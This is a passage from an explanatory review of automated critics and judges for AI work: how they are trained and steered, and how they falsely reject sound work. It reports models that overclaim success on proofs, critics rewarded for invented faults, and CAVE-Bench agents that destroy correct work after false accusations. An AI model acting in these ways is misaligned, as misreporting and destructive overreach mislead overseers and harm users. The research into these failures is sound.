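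Dividing the proof also saved money. Twelve reviews of the whole proof raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 from 0.78 to 0.87, slightly above the progressive method's 0.85. But they cost about 7 cents per proof, compared with 1.4 cents for the progressive method and 0.6 cents for a single review. With the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, the progressive method did slightly better than twelve full reviews, at less than a third of the cost.

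### Were the false rejections really false?

Since a single objection decides the verdict, the method depends on objections being sound. Huang and colleagues examined proofs that the progressive method had rejected but the benchmark's human graders had marked as correct. They classified each reported error as critical but missed by the graders, minor, or unfounded.

| Model | Cases examined | Unfounded | Minor error | Critical error |
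|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

Eight of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's ten apparent false rejections were correct, and the human labels were wrong. Half of GPT-5-mini's were also correct. If those 20 cases are typical, GPT-5-mini's real false rejection rate is closer to 7% than to 14%, and the progressive method improves discrimination more than it appears to when measured against the published labels.

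With Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of the 20 objections were unfounded. The method still raised this model's balanced F1 from 0.52 to 0.79, because the model had been missing so many errors before. Balanced F1 can therefore improve greatly even when almost all the false rejections rest on unfounded objections. The veto raises both the reviewer's chance of finding a real error and its chance of reporting one that doesn't exist, and only the stronger models reported few nonexistent errors.

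The audit was one-sided because it looked only at rejections that counted against the method. Some of the rejections that counted in its favour may also have rested on wrong labels or mistaken objections. The researchers sorted the rejections themselves, and their treatment of minor errors is debatable. They say that whether a minor error justifies rejection is subjective, but they had instructed the reviewers to accept proofs with minor errors. By that standard, 11 of GPT-5's 20 rejections were mistakes.

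Huang and colleagues also used the verdicts as feedback, and a model revised its solution until the reviewers found no error. On the six problems of the 2025 Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 13 points out of 42 without review, 17 with twelve full reviews per round and 22 with the progressive method. The reviewed versions used roughly eight to ten times as many tokens. The total rose even though some revisions were harmful, and on the fifth problem the score fell from six points to four with either kind of review. Six problems are too few to rank the methods with confidence.

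Huang and colleagues suggest using progressive checks to review software without running it, though they tested the method only on mathematics. It may work less well on an agent's log than on a proof. A wrong step usually invalidates a proof unless someone repairs it, but an agent can run a faulty command, see the error message and fix the problem a few steps later. A reviewer that concentrates on one part of the log could find a real mistake there and veto a task that the agent went on to complete correctly.

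## The case for training critics to find faults

A critic with a veto can reject good work over a fault that doesn't exist. Under pessimistic verification, nearly all of one small model's false rejections happened this way. Training is meant to improve the critic's objections. The argument for training is that a prompt can make a critic harsher but can't teach it which faults matter in a particular kind of work. A critic might learn that from thousands of examples whose outcomes are already known.

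*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain prompt for checking maths solutions with one that told the model to recalculate each step and be "as critical as possible". With the harsher prompt, the very small Qwen3-1.7B located the first error in 16% of faulty solutions instead of 12%, averaged over four sets of problems, but its false rejections rose from 14.5% to 39.5%. The larger Qwen3-8B located more errors with the harsher prompt (61% instead of 55%) and rejected slightly fewer correct solutions. The same wording did not help Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode on harder competition problems, so the researchers had to use a different prompt there.

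### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that writes critiques of code, was a well-known early attempt to train a critic. Raters often miss the faults in ordinary model-written code, so they can't easily tell whether a critique found them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) therefore paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The programmers also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

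The same programmer then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and the critic learned through reinforcement learning to write critiques that this model scored highly. Raters agreed with each other more when they knew what the bug was. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse, even at finding bugs that nobody had inserted.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported nonexistent bugs more often. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary or trivial one.

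OpenAI used a search to control this trade-off. The search forces the critic to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats this for four rounds. From the 28 resulting critiques, it picks the one with the highest value of

reward model score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. Developers can therefore adjust the critic's strictness by changing the bonus, without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training other models.

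Training on critiques also seems to have improved the model's ability to tell real faults from false ones. CriticGPT without the search found more of the naturally occurring bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and a larger share of its claims were sound.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, raters who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers that heavily. The critic evidently found real faults that people had missed, though some raters may have deferred to it.

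These tests used short pieces of code rather than agents' work. They also compared critiques without collecting verdicts, so they give no false acceptance or false rejection rates. Most of the training examples contained an inserted bug, so the critic had little practice with bug-free code. Trębacz and colleagues describe CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical deployment. Their later reviewer benefited from both dedicated training and its tools.

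### DeepSeek's check on invented faults

CriticGPT lost reward for inventing a bug only if its reward model had learned to recognise invented bugs. The Chinese company DeepSeek later built a separate check for invented faults. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained critic of mathematical proofs, called a verifier. The verifier lists the faults it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

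Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. At first, the verifier's reward depended on how close it came to their score:

score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

Suppose the experts gave a proof 0 because it divides by zero in the seventh line. A verifier can miss that error, invent one in the third line, and still earn the full reward for giving the proof 0. Training then reinforces the invented complaint along with the correct score.

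To prevent this, DeepSeek trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to read the proof and the critique and judge whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of critiques, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their grades. Its own grade then entered the verifier's reward:

reward = format × score reward × critique grade

The format term is 1 if the answer has the required parts and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied together, a correct score no longer earns any reward if the critique's grade is 0.

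With this change, the average grade of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave these grades, and the verifier had been rewarded for earning high grades from it, so part of the rise may come from critiques that suit this grader. Even without more accurate scores, better critiques are useful when they go back to an agent as feedback.

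The check also allowed DeepSeek to label new proofs without experts. The verifier writes many independent critiques of a proof, and several runs of the meta-verifier vote on whether each reported fault is real. The proof receives the lowest score that any critique gave it, provided enough of the critiques with that score pass the check. It receives full marks if no reported fault survives, and DeepSeek sends unclear cases to experts or discards them. A minority of critiques can therefore still lower a proof's score, but only if their objections pass the check. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figures.

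DeepSeek also used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. When this model had to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. In training, 76% of its possible reward therefore came from the proof and 24% from an accurate and well-founded assessment of it. If the proof fails completely, the model can still get a reward of 0.24 for correctly explaining why, but it gets nothing if it claims the proof is perfect.

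*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the same kind of check to an image verifier, but this verifier has to explain its verdict only when it rejects. It therefore loses reward for an unfounded rejection but doesn't have to explain an acceptance, which might push it back towards accepting too much.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The check on critiques is needed because correct verdicts do not reliably come with correct reasons. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral problems. Experts had identified the errors in each proof and separated fatal ones from those a small correction would fix.

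The models caught 57.5% of the faulty proofs on average when judged on their verdicts alone, but 45.2% when their explanations also had to match the experts' analysis. Roughly one in five apparent catches therefore lacked an adequate reason. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 37.9% to 35.0%. Another language model graded the explanations, but it could compare them with the experts' analysis, and it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. Some of the failed explanations may have been incomplete rather than wrong.

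A judge can easily reach the right verdict by luck when there are only two options. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that when models chose the better of two responses, the share of correct choices that came with flawed critiques ranged from 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 44% for a small specialised judge. Such mismatches were rare on maths problems with many possible answers.

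In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the response that human experts preferred. In its explanation, o3 pointed out that the other response exceeded the limit and never named the product. The explanation from o3-mini praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters", and gave none of the experts' four reasons. It would presumably have accepted an overlong advertisement with the same heading.

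Wang and colleagues found that training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons match the experts' reasons less closely. They then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the reasons, much as DeepSeek did, and the share of expert reasons that the judge gave rose from 25% to 37%. In this case the verdicts also improved, by 3 percentage points on one benchmark and 7 on another, compared with verdict-only training.

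The proofs also show why it is hard to tell which faults matter. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 correct proofs in the sample that Kong and colleagues analysed, and in 94 of them it mistook something harmless for a real error, such as the omission of a step that mathematicians conventionally leave out. To see whether training could fix this, Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much more lenient model, adding one component at a time. The table gives verdict errors on 94 proofs held out of the training data. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

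| Version | False acceptance | False rejection | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4% | 23.9% | 0.7 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 32.7% | 34.5% | 0.8 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 27.9% | 33.9% | 1.0 |
| With more difficult, mostly faulty proofs | 20.2% | 43.2% | 1.0 |
| With added correct proofs | 23.0% | 18.6% | 1.6 |
| With eight checks, any of which can veto | 15.0% | 20.6% | 1.9 |

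Verdict-only training mostly made the model stricter. Adding more faulty proofs made it even stricter without improving discrimination. Discrimination improved greatly when Kong and colleagues added about 1,200 correct proofs, which they made by having models repair faulty ones according to the experts' suggestions. A repaired proof resembles the original except where the error was, so a critic may learn from such pairs which differences matter. Even without the veto, the trained model did better than a single review by GPT-5.5, whose d′ on these proofs was about 1.2.

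With only 94 proofs, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. The trained model had not seen these proofs before, but it may have seen some of the problems in training.

### Training on coding agents' runs

*SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) applies this approach to complete runs by a coding agent, including its commands, their results and the final patch. In each run, the agent tried to fix an issue in a software project, and automated tests determined whether it had succeeded.

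Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate GPT-5.5's explanations of why one run succeeded and another failed on the same issue. This stage used 10,390 runs, half of them successful. The second stage was reinforcement learning on a much larger set, also half successful, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 otherwise. The test set contained 43,445 runs on different issues, 66% of them successful.

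| Version | False acceptance | False rejection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 37.6% | 32.7% | 66% |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.9% | 14.8% | 78% |

Before training, the model rejected only 68 runs and often gave no usable verdict. After imitation training, it no longer accepted everything, but its accuracy was 66%, the same as if it had accepted every run. Reinforcement learning then more than halved false rejections while false acceptance barely changed, and d′ rose from about 0.8 to 1.4. The trained critic was therefore better at recognising sound work, but it still accepted more than a third of failed runs.

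The critic's performance also varied with the source of the tasks. On R2E-Gym, one of the three sources, it accepted 48% of failed runs and rejected 33% of successful ones. All the runs came from the same agent, so it's unclear how well the critic would judge another agent's runs. Hu and Chong have not yet tested whether its explanations are grounded in the run. The critic's reward in the second stage depended only on its verdict, and DeepSeek found that this arrangement could reward invented faults.

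Shum and colleagues varied the balance of successes and failures in the training data for another critic of coding agents. The balance affected calibration much more than discrimination. When they went from two successes per failure to eight failures per success, AUROC on one agent's runs fell only from 0.805 to 0.778, but the average gap between the critic's predicted probabilities and the actual success rate rose from 0.08 to 0.35. A critic trained mainly on failures will therefore probably need its scores corrected before a developer can use them with an acceptance threshold.

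Shum and colleagues also found that a common test of trained critics, picking the best of several attempts, can hide their weaknesses. Two critics did almost equally well on it, but their AUROC differed by 0.095. When each served as the reward for training an agent, the critic with the higher AUROC produced steady improvement, while the other caused training to collapse.

### Adjusting strictness inside the model

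Zhou and colleagues looked for strictness in their critic model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. The critic checks a maths solution step by step and either names the first wrong step or accepts the whole solution. In failed reviews, its reasoning often seemed only to justify a verdict it had already reached. The researchers therefore examined the activations at the blank line before each paragraph of the review, when the critic had not yet written anything about the next step.

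The researchers had the critic review each faulty solution 16 times and kept the solutions where it sometimes found the error and sometimes missed it. They averaged the critic's activations before correct rejections and subtracted the average before false acceptances. The result is a direction that makes the critic stricter when added to its activations during a new review. They built a lenient direction in the same way from reviews of correct solutions.

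In one example, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, and the critic accepted it. When the strict direction was added, the critic worked out that the answer should be x + 59. So some false acceptances seem to occur because the critic doesn't check, even though it could find the error.

At the best setting for Qwen3-8B, the strict direction cut *under-critical* errors (accepting a faulty solution) by 33.3%. The lenient direction cut *over-critical* errors (rejecting a correct solution) by 56.5%. But applying either direction to every solution tended to increase the opposite kind of error.

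VerifySteer applies the directions selectively. A small classifier uses the critic's activations to estimate whether the solution is correct. The method then makes the critic stricter if the solution is probably wrong and more lenient if it is probably right, and makes no adjustment when the estimate falls in between. It also skips any point in the review where the activations already lean in the chosen direction.

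| Critic and test | First error located, before → after | False rejection, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, four sets of maths problems | 16% → 19% | 39% → 31% |
| Qwen3-8B, four sets of maths problems | 61% → 64% | 17% → 16% |
| FARE-20B, competition problems | 29% → 37% | 24% → 19% |

Both kinds of result improved, though only slightly for Qwen3-8B. The middle column also counts a critic as failing when it rejects a faulty solution but names the wrong step, so its figures are not false acceptance rates. FARE-20B had already been trained as a critic on 2.5 million examples, so steering can add to the benefits of training. On the same competition problems, a majority vote over eight reviews reduced FARE-20B's false rejections further, to 13%, but didn't help it locate errors.

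VerifySteer depends on labelled examples even though it doesn't retrain the critic. Its classifier was trained on thousands of solutions marked correct or faulty, and the classifier's judgment of a solution steers the critic's verdict. Some of the improvement probably comes from adding this second judgment.

### Critics that fall behind

A trained critic may soon become less reliable because the agents it judges keep changing. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that used no reference answers. Its false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model producing the answers became stronger. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most trained judges did fairly well on responses from older models but had difficulty with those from newer ones. Continued training on new responses gave a better balance between the two than training only on stronger or only on weaker responses.

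The Qwen team concludes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward stays effective as a coding agent improves, so developers have to keep improving the critic too. DeepSeek's automatic labelling is one way to do this, because each new generation of proofs supplies training examples for the next verifier. The method relies on the meta-verifier still recognising real faults as they become subtler. Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, but if no critique reports a fault, the meta-verifier never checks it and the procedure labels the proof as correct.

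## The case that mandated fault-finding rejects sound work

The main objection to all of these remedies is that a model asked to find a fault tends to report one, whether or not the work has any. A person can ignore a weak complaint, but an automated loop sends the work back, and the agent may then change something that was right. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) had models name three specific flaws in their own answers, which set the number of complaints before the models had looked for any. It concedes that a model with nothing to check its answer against may name three points of style rather than substance.

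### Three prompts for the same code

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, measured how often models reject correct code. They took more than 700 short Python problems from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each problem's description and a correct solution, without running the code. Each model did this under three prompts:

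- The first asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no.
- The second also asked for a short explanation.
- The third asked for a verdict, an explanation if the verdict was no, and then a corrected version of the code.

GPT-4o rejected 48% of the correct HumanEval solutions under the first prompt, 78% under the second and 89% under the third. Its false rejection rate also rose by about 33 percentage points on each of the other two collections. Only GPT-4o lost as much as the roughly 20 to 40 points that Jin and Chen attribute to the longest prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false rejection rate rose by 2 to 11 points, and Gemini's by at most 6.

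This test had no faulty code, so it couldn't show whether the longer prompts also caught more bugs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) paired each correct solution with a buggy one, for a total of more than 1,400 programs. It also replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added two open models. The table gives the HumanEval results, with the false acceptance rate followed by the false rejection rate.

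| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% / 26.2% | 0% / 58.5% | 0% / 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% / 26.2% | 1.2% / 34.1% | 0.6% / 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% / 25.6% | 7.3% / 23.2% | 5.5% / 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% / 35.9% | 14.6% / 31.1% | 4.9% / 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% / 57.3% | 6.7% / 86.6% | 6.1% / 84.1% |

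From the first prompt to the third, every model accepted fewer buggy programs but rejected more correct ones, which was usually a poor trade. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs under the first prompt and almost none under the third, but its rejections of correct programs rose from 184 to 451. That is about 14 extra false rejections for each false acceptance avoided, in a set where half of the programs were buggy. The ratio gets worse as an agent succeeds more often.

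These models were already strict under the shortest prompt, whereas the judges of student feedback and web tasks were lenient. One likely reason is that most of the bugs were deliberate changes to short functions rather than mistakes that a coding agent had already missed.

The rates also vary between and within the studies. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 48% of correct HumanEval solutions in the first study and 26% in the second. In the second study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejection rate on HumanEval under the longest prompt is 36% in one table and 46% in another. This variation is much too small to explain the rise in GPT-4o's false rejections, but differences of a few points mean little.

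### Why asking for a fix invites a rejection

In the longest prompt, the second and third steps both begin "If your answer was NO", so a model can complete every step only if it answers no. The request for a correction therefore suggests that there is something to correct. Mandated skepticism has a similar presupposition, but states it openly by telling the model to assume failure.

The order of the steps supports this account. The prompt requires the verdict first, so the explanation and the fix come too late to inform it, but the instruction to write them can still affect the verdict. In 61 cases GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict, and in 93% of those it had rejected code that its explanation supported.

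The second prompt is a useful comparison because it has the model explain why the code does or does not meet the requirement, without favoring either answer. Compared with asking for a bare verdict, it greatly increased false rejections for GPT-4o and Llama but reduced them on all three collections for Mistral. The third prompt produced more false rejections than the second for four of the five models on every collection. The exception was Llama, which was already rejecting more than 85% of correct code.

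The third prompt adds the fix and also asks for an explanation only after a rejection. Jin and Chen did not test these two changes separately, so either could produce the effect. A developer can avoid both by also asking for something after an acceptance, such as the evidence that each requirement is met. BLACKSWAN's prompt instead reduces the pressure by letting the critic return an empty list of suspicions.

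### What counts as a false rejection

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and a critic rejects a solution, claiming that it crashes on an empty list. If the solution handles empty lists, the critic has invented the fault. If it does crash, but the surrounding program never passes it an empty list, the fault is real but trivial. If it crashes and the task says that the function must accept any list, the critic is right and the benchmark has wrongly labelled the solution as correct, perhaps because no test uses an empty list.

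A critic may reject work labeled correct because it invented a fault, found a trivial one, or found a real one that the label missed. Studies usually count all three as false rejections, though only the invented fault is clearly the critic's mistake. Whether a trivial fault justifies rejection depends on what the user wants. When the label missed a real fault, the critic was right, and any judge that accepted the work was wrong but is scored as correct.

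A critic's measured false rejection rate can be well above its true rate when a benchmark labels faulty solutions as correct. If a critic rejects 30 of 100 solutions labeled correct, its measured rate is 30%. But if 15 of those rejections rest on invented faults, 5 on trivial ones and 10 on serious faults that the benchmark missed, then only 90 of the solutions are really correct, and the critic wrongly rejected 20 of them, or 22%. A lenient judge that accepted all 100 would have no recorded false rejections or false acceptances, even though 10 of the solutions were faulty.

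Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting supposedly correct code by the main complaint.

| Complaint | Share of false rejections |
|---|---|
| The logic is wrong or a step is missing | 48.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the task never stated | 14.1% |
| The code mishandles a boundary, for instance by stopping one step early | 13.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the model misread | 11.7% |
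| Other complaints, including speed, style and rounding | 12.8% |

Complaints about speed or style, the clearest examples of trivial faults, were rare. In most explanations, the critic claimed that the code would give wrong results, often without giving an input that would show it. This suggests that invented faults were the main problem, but the categories can't establish how common they were, because each one depends on the benchmark's label being right. A critic that correctly found an unhandled case would be counted in the table as having added a requirement or made a false claim about the logic.

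Some of the labels may well be wrong. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a description can allow several behaviours while the reference solution implements only one. MBPP's descriptions are often a single sentence, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of its correct solutions when giving only a verdict, compared with 26.2% on HumanEval. Disagreement about what the task required might explain part of that gap. In the audit of rejected mathematical proofs, label errors made up anywhere from one in twenty apparent false rejections for a small model to eight in ten for a strong one, so assuming a fixed correction would be unwise.

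### Changing the question, or running the fix

In their first study, Jin and Chen also tried two prompts that don't ask for a fix. In one, the model lists everything the code has to do, then marks each item as satisfied or not. In the other, it summarises what the program should do, describes what the code does, and compares the two point by point. The table gives false rejection rates.

| Model | Problems | Verdict only | List requirements first | Compare behaviour |
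|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 47.6% | 28.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | MBPP | 36.3% | 51.7% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o | QuixBugs | 37.5% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 40.9% | 32.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP | 33.5% | 30.9% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | QuixBugs | 27.5% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HumanEval | 22.0% | 17.1% | 22.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MBPP | 43.1% | 33.9% | 37.3% |
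| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | QuixBugs | 20.0% | 22.5% | 17.5% |

Each prompt reduced false rejections in seven of the nine comparisons. So a long prompt doesn't have to make a model over-critical, and its instructions seem to matter more than its length. But asking GPT-4o to list requirements on MBPP raised false rejections by about 15 points. The model is told to include edge cases in its list, which may lead it to add requirements when the description is very short.

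But Jin and Chen tested no faulty code, so they can't show whether the new prompts improved the models' judgement or only made them more lenient. The two-step judge of web and desktop tasks also stated the standard before assessing the work, and its false acceptances fell while its false rejections mostly rose slightly. The judges of web and desktop tasks had been lenient before the change, while Jin and Chen's had been strict, so stating the standard first might correct a bias in either direction, though neither study tested that.

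The second study's remedy uses the proposed fix as evidence. When a model rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, a filter runs both on the benchmark's tests and on further tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. It then decides as follows:

- If both versions pass and behave the same way, the fix was unnecessary, so the filter accepts the original.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the fix has broken working code, and the filter again accepts the original.
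- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the extra tests may demand too much. The filter goes back to the benchmark's tests and asks the model to judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If that settles nothing, the original verdict stands.

The averages below cover all five models under the longest prompt.

| Problems | False rejection, before → after | False acceptance, before → after |
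|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

False rejections fell by more than half, while false acceptances rose very little. However, the filter uses the benchmark's own tests, which also help define what counts as correct. A developer with such tests could run them directly on the agent's work and would have much less need for a judge. A developer without a reliable test suite could use only the filter's generated tests, and Jin and Chen give no results for those alone.

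In a deployed system, the filter would also discard some correct objections along with the invented ones, because it can't recognise a fault that the tests miss. If the original code and the fix both pass, it treats the objection as needless unless one of the extra tests exposes the difference. Jin and Chen think weak tests explain why false acceptance rose most on QuixBugs.

### What a loop does with a false rejection

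*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) provides early evidence of the harm that false rejections do in a loop. GPT-4 attempted puzzles, checked its own answers and tried again after each rejection, up to 15 times. When checking answers to a graph-colouring puzzle, it rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions. The loop solved 2% of these puzzles, compared with 16% for GPT-4's first answers, because it kept discarding correct solutions for later, worse ones. The loop also did worse than the first answers on two of the other three kinds of puzzle. On the third, a block-stacking problem, GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans, and the loop raised success from 40% to 55%.

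*Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tested how an answering model responds to unreliable criticism. Its "hypercritical" judge calls every answer wrong, so its false acceptance rate is zero and its false rejection rate is 100%. The answering model was told to assess the criticism and revise only when warranted. Even so, a stock complaint with no reasons cut GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 96.5% to 76.0%. When the judge supported its complaint with made-up studies and statistics, accuracy fell to 54.6%.

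Criticism with the made-up evidence did lead GPT-4o to correct 58% of its wrong first answers, but it had given very few wrong answers. For every 1,000 questions, these figures imply about 20 corrected answers and about 440 right answers turned into wrong ones.

OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, was much harder to mislead. Under the same judge, its accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.4%, which implies that about 8 answers per 1,000 changed from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong. Its accuracy fell further on WinoGrande, a set of two-choice questions, where a more conversational judge reduced it from 91.3% to 77.5%. With only two choices, telling a model that its answer is wrong also tells it which answer to give instead.

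GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B often alternated between right and wrong answers over four rounds of criticism, so the result depended partly on when the loop stopped. Citations to real web pages did the most harm. Ming and colleagues selected questions for which a web search could find plausible support for a wrong answer. Most of the stronger models lost more than half of their accuracy on these questions. A mistaken objection can still cite a real source, which is also a limit of Adversarial Review's requirement to cite code.

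These are short questions, and no sensible developer would use a judge that rejects everything. Systems built to improve their own output show a milder version of the problem. *ExeCRE* (2026) tested two earlier self-correction methods for code, TextGrad and ConTested, and both called for changes to correct programs on many problems. Some of those changes were harmless but still used computation. In *CyberCorrect* (2026), 22.7% of corrections made the output worse when a model simply tried again. The share fell to 8.2% when the system stopped once improvement stalled, broke off back-and-forth changes and could restore an earlier version.

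Criticism sometimes does more good than harm. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that adding a self-criticism step improved how models revised mathematical answers in most settings and made few correct answers wrong. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B gained most, and its accuracy on one set of 500 problems rose from 55.6% to 58.0%. The same critic can help a weak model and harm a stronger one, because the weak model has more wrong answers to fix and fewer right ones to lose.

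### False accusations against finished work

An agent can do more damage than a model answering questions, because it can delete files or change a live service. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, measured this with CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 tasks in six domains. Each scored run starts from correct work that the agent has either just completed or inherited with a record of why it was done that way. The agent then reads a false claim, in a message, file or note, that this work caused a later problem. It cannot get the facts that would disprove the claim, for example because they are on another company's system. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

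In one task, a manager blames an approved security certificate for a website fault. No replacement is available, and removing the certificate would cut off secure access to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged both facts and removed the certificate anyway. Three other models kept it and asked the provider to check.

The benchmark measures damage by replaying a fixed set of later events, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website, and counting the failures. A run is considered damaged if even one event fails. Mao and colleagues tested 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running coding agents. The table shows half of them.

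| Model | Accepted the accusation, at least partly | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

The models at the top of the table did more damage than their acceptance of blame would suggest. In 59% of the runs where Claude Opus 5 damaged the work, it had first cited the evidence in the work's favour. The weakest models mostly accepted the blame and then acted on it. An agent can evidently recognise that an objection lacks support and still act on it.

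The accusations here came from colleagues, documents and the agent's own notes, so these rates don't directly measure how agents respond to a judge model. They may still be relevant, because a judge's verdict usually reaches the agent as an instruction within its normal workflow, and accusations did the most harm there. When the accusation was part of the project's standing instructions, agents accepted it and damaged the work in 39.7% of runs. Harm was also unusually high when the accusation came from someone in authority or when the agent was working in a loop towards a set goal.

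The rate of damage also depended on the software the model ran in. Grok 4.5 damaged 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode, a rival program, though it overlooked the evidence only slightly more often in OpenCode.

Mao and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage, using GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 in four such programs. Without protection, these agents damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. A written rule requiring them to have new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced this to 13.2%. The rate was 11.9% when the researchers blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action, and 10.8% when they blocked these actions only if the agent seemed to be giving in or overlooking evidence.

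Every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false, so an agent that never changed finished work would get a perfect score. The evidence the rule requires is also never available in these tasks, so following the rule produces the same result as ignoring all criticism. In ordinary use, some objections are correct, and the same protections would delay or prevent the necessary repairs whenever the agent couldn't obtain proof.

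## Whether skepticism improves judgement or only makes acceptance rarer

A skeptical critic usually accepts less failed work and rejects more sound work than an ordinary judge does. It may be better at telling the two apart, or it may only be stricter. The difference matters because an ordinary judge can be made stricter without a new prompt or a second model. If the judge gives each patch a probability of being correct and the system accepts everything above 70%, raising the cutoff to 90% makes acceptance rarer.

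Rescaling the judge's scores has the same effect as moving the cutoff. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, point out that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the work in the same order, so a system that accepts a fixed number of items will accept the same ones. Skepticism is therefore worth adding only if it changes the order. Sometimes it does, as in the phone alarm example, where BLACKSWAN's critic found a cancelled meeting that the confirming reviewer never saw. Moving the cutoff could not have revealed that meeting. The dispute is about how often this happens and how often the critic only lowers its confidence in everything.

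Telling a model to be cautious might even make it worse at ranking good answers above bad ones. Cacioli prompted two small models to be cautious when answering factual questions. Their thresholds barely changed, but their discrimination fell by 0.11 to 0.25 on a scale comparable to d′.

### Bug-finding review of 100 coding tasks

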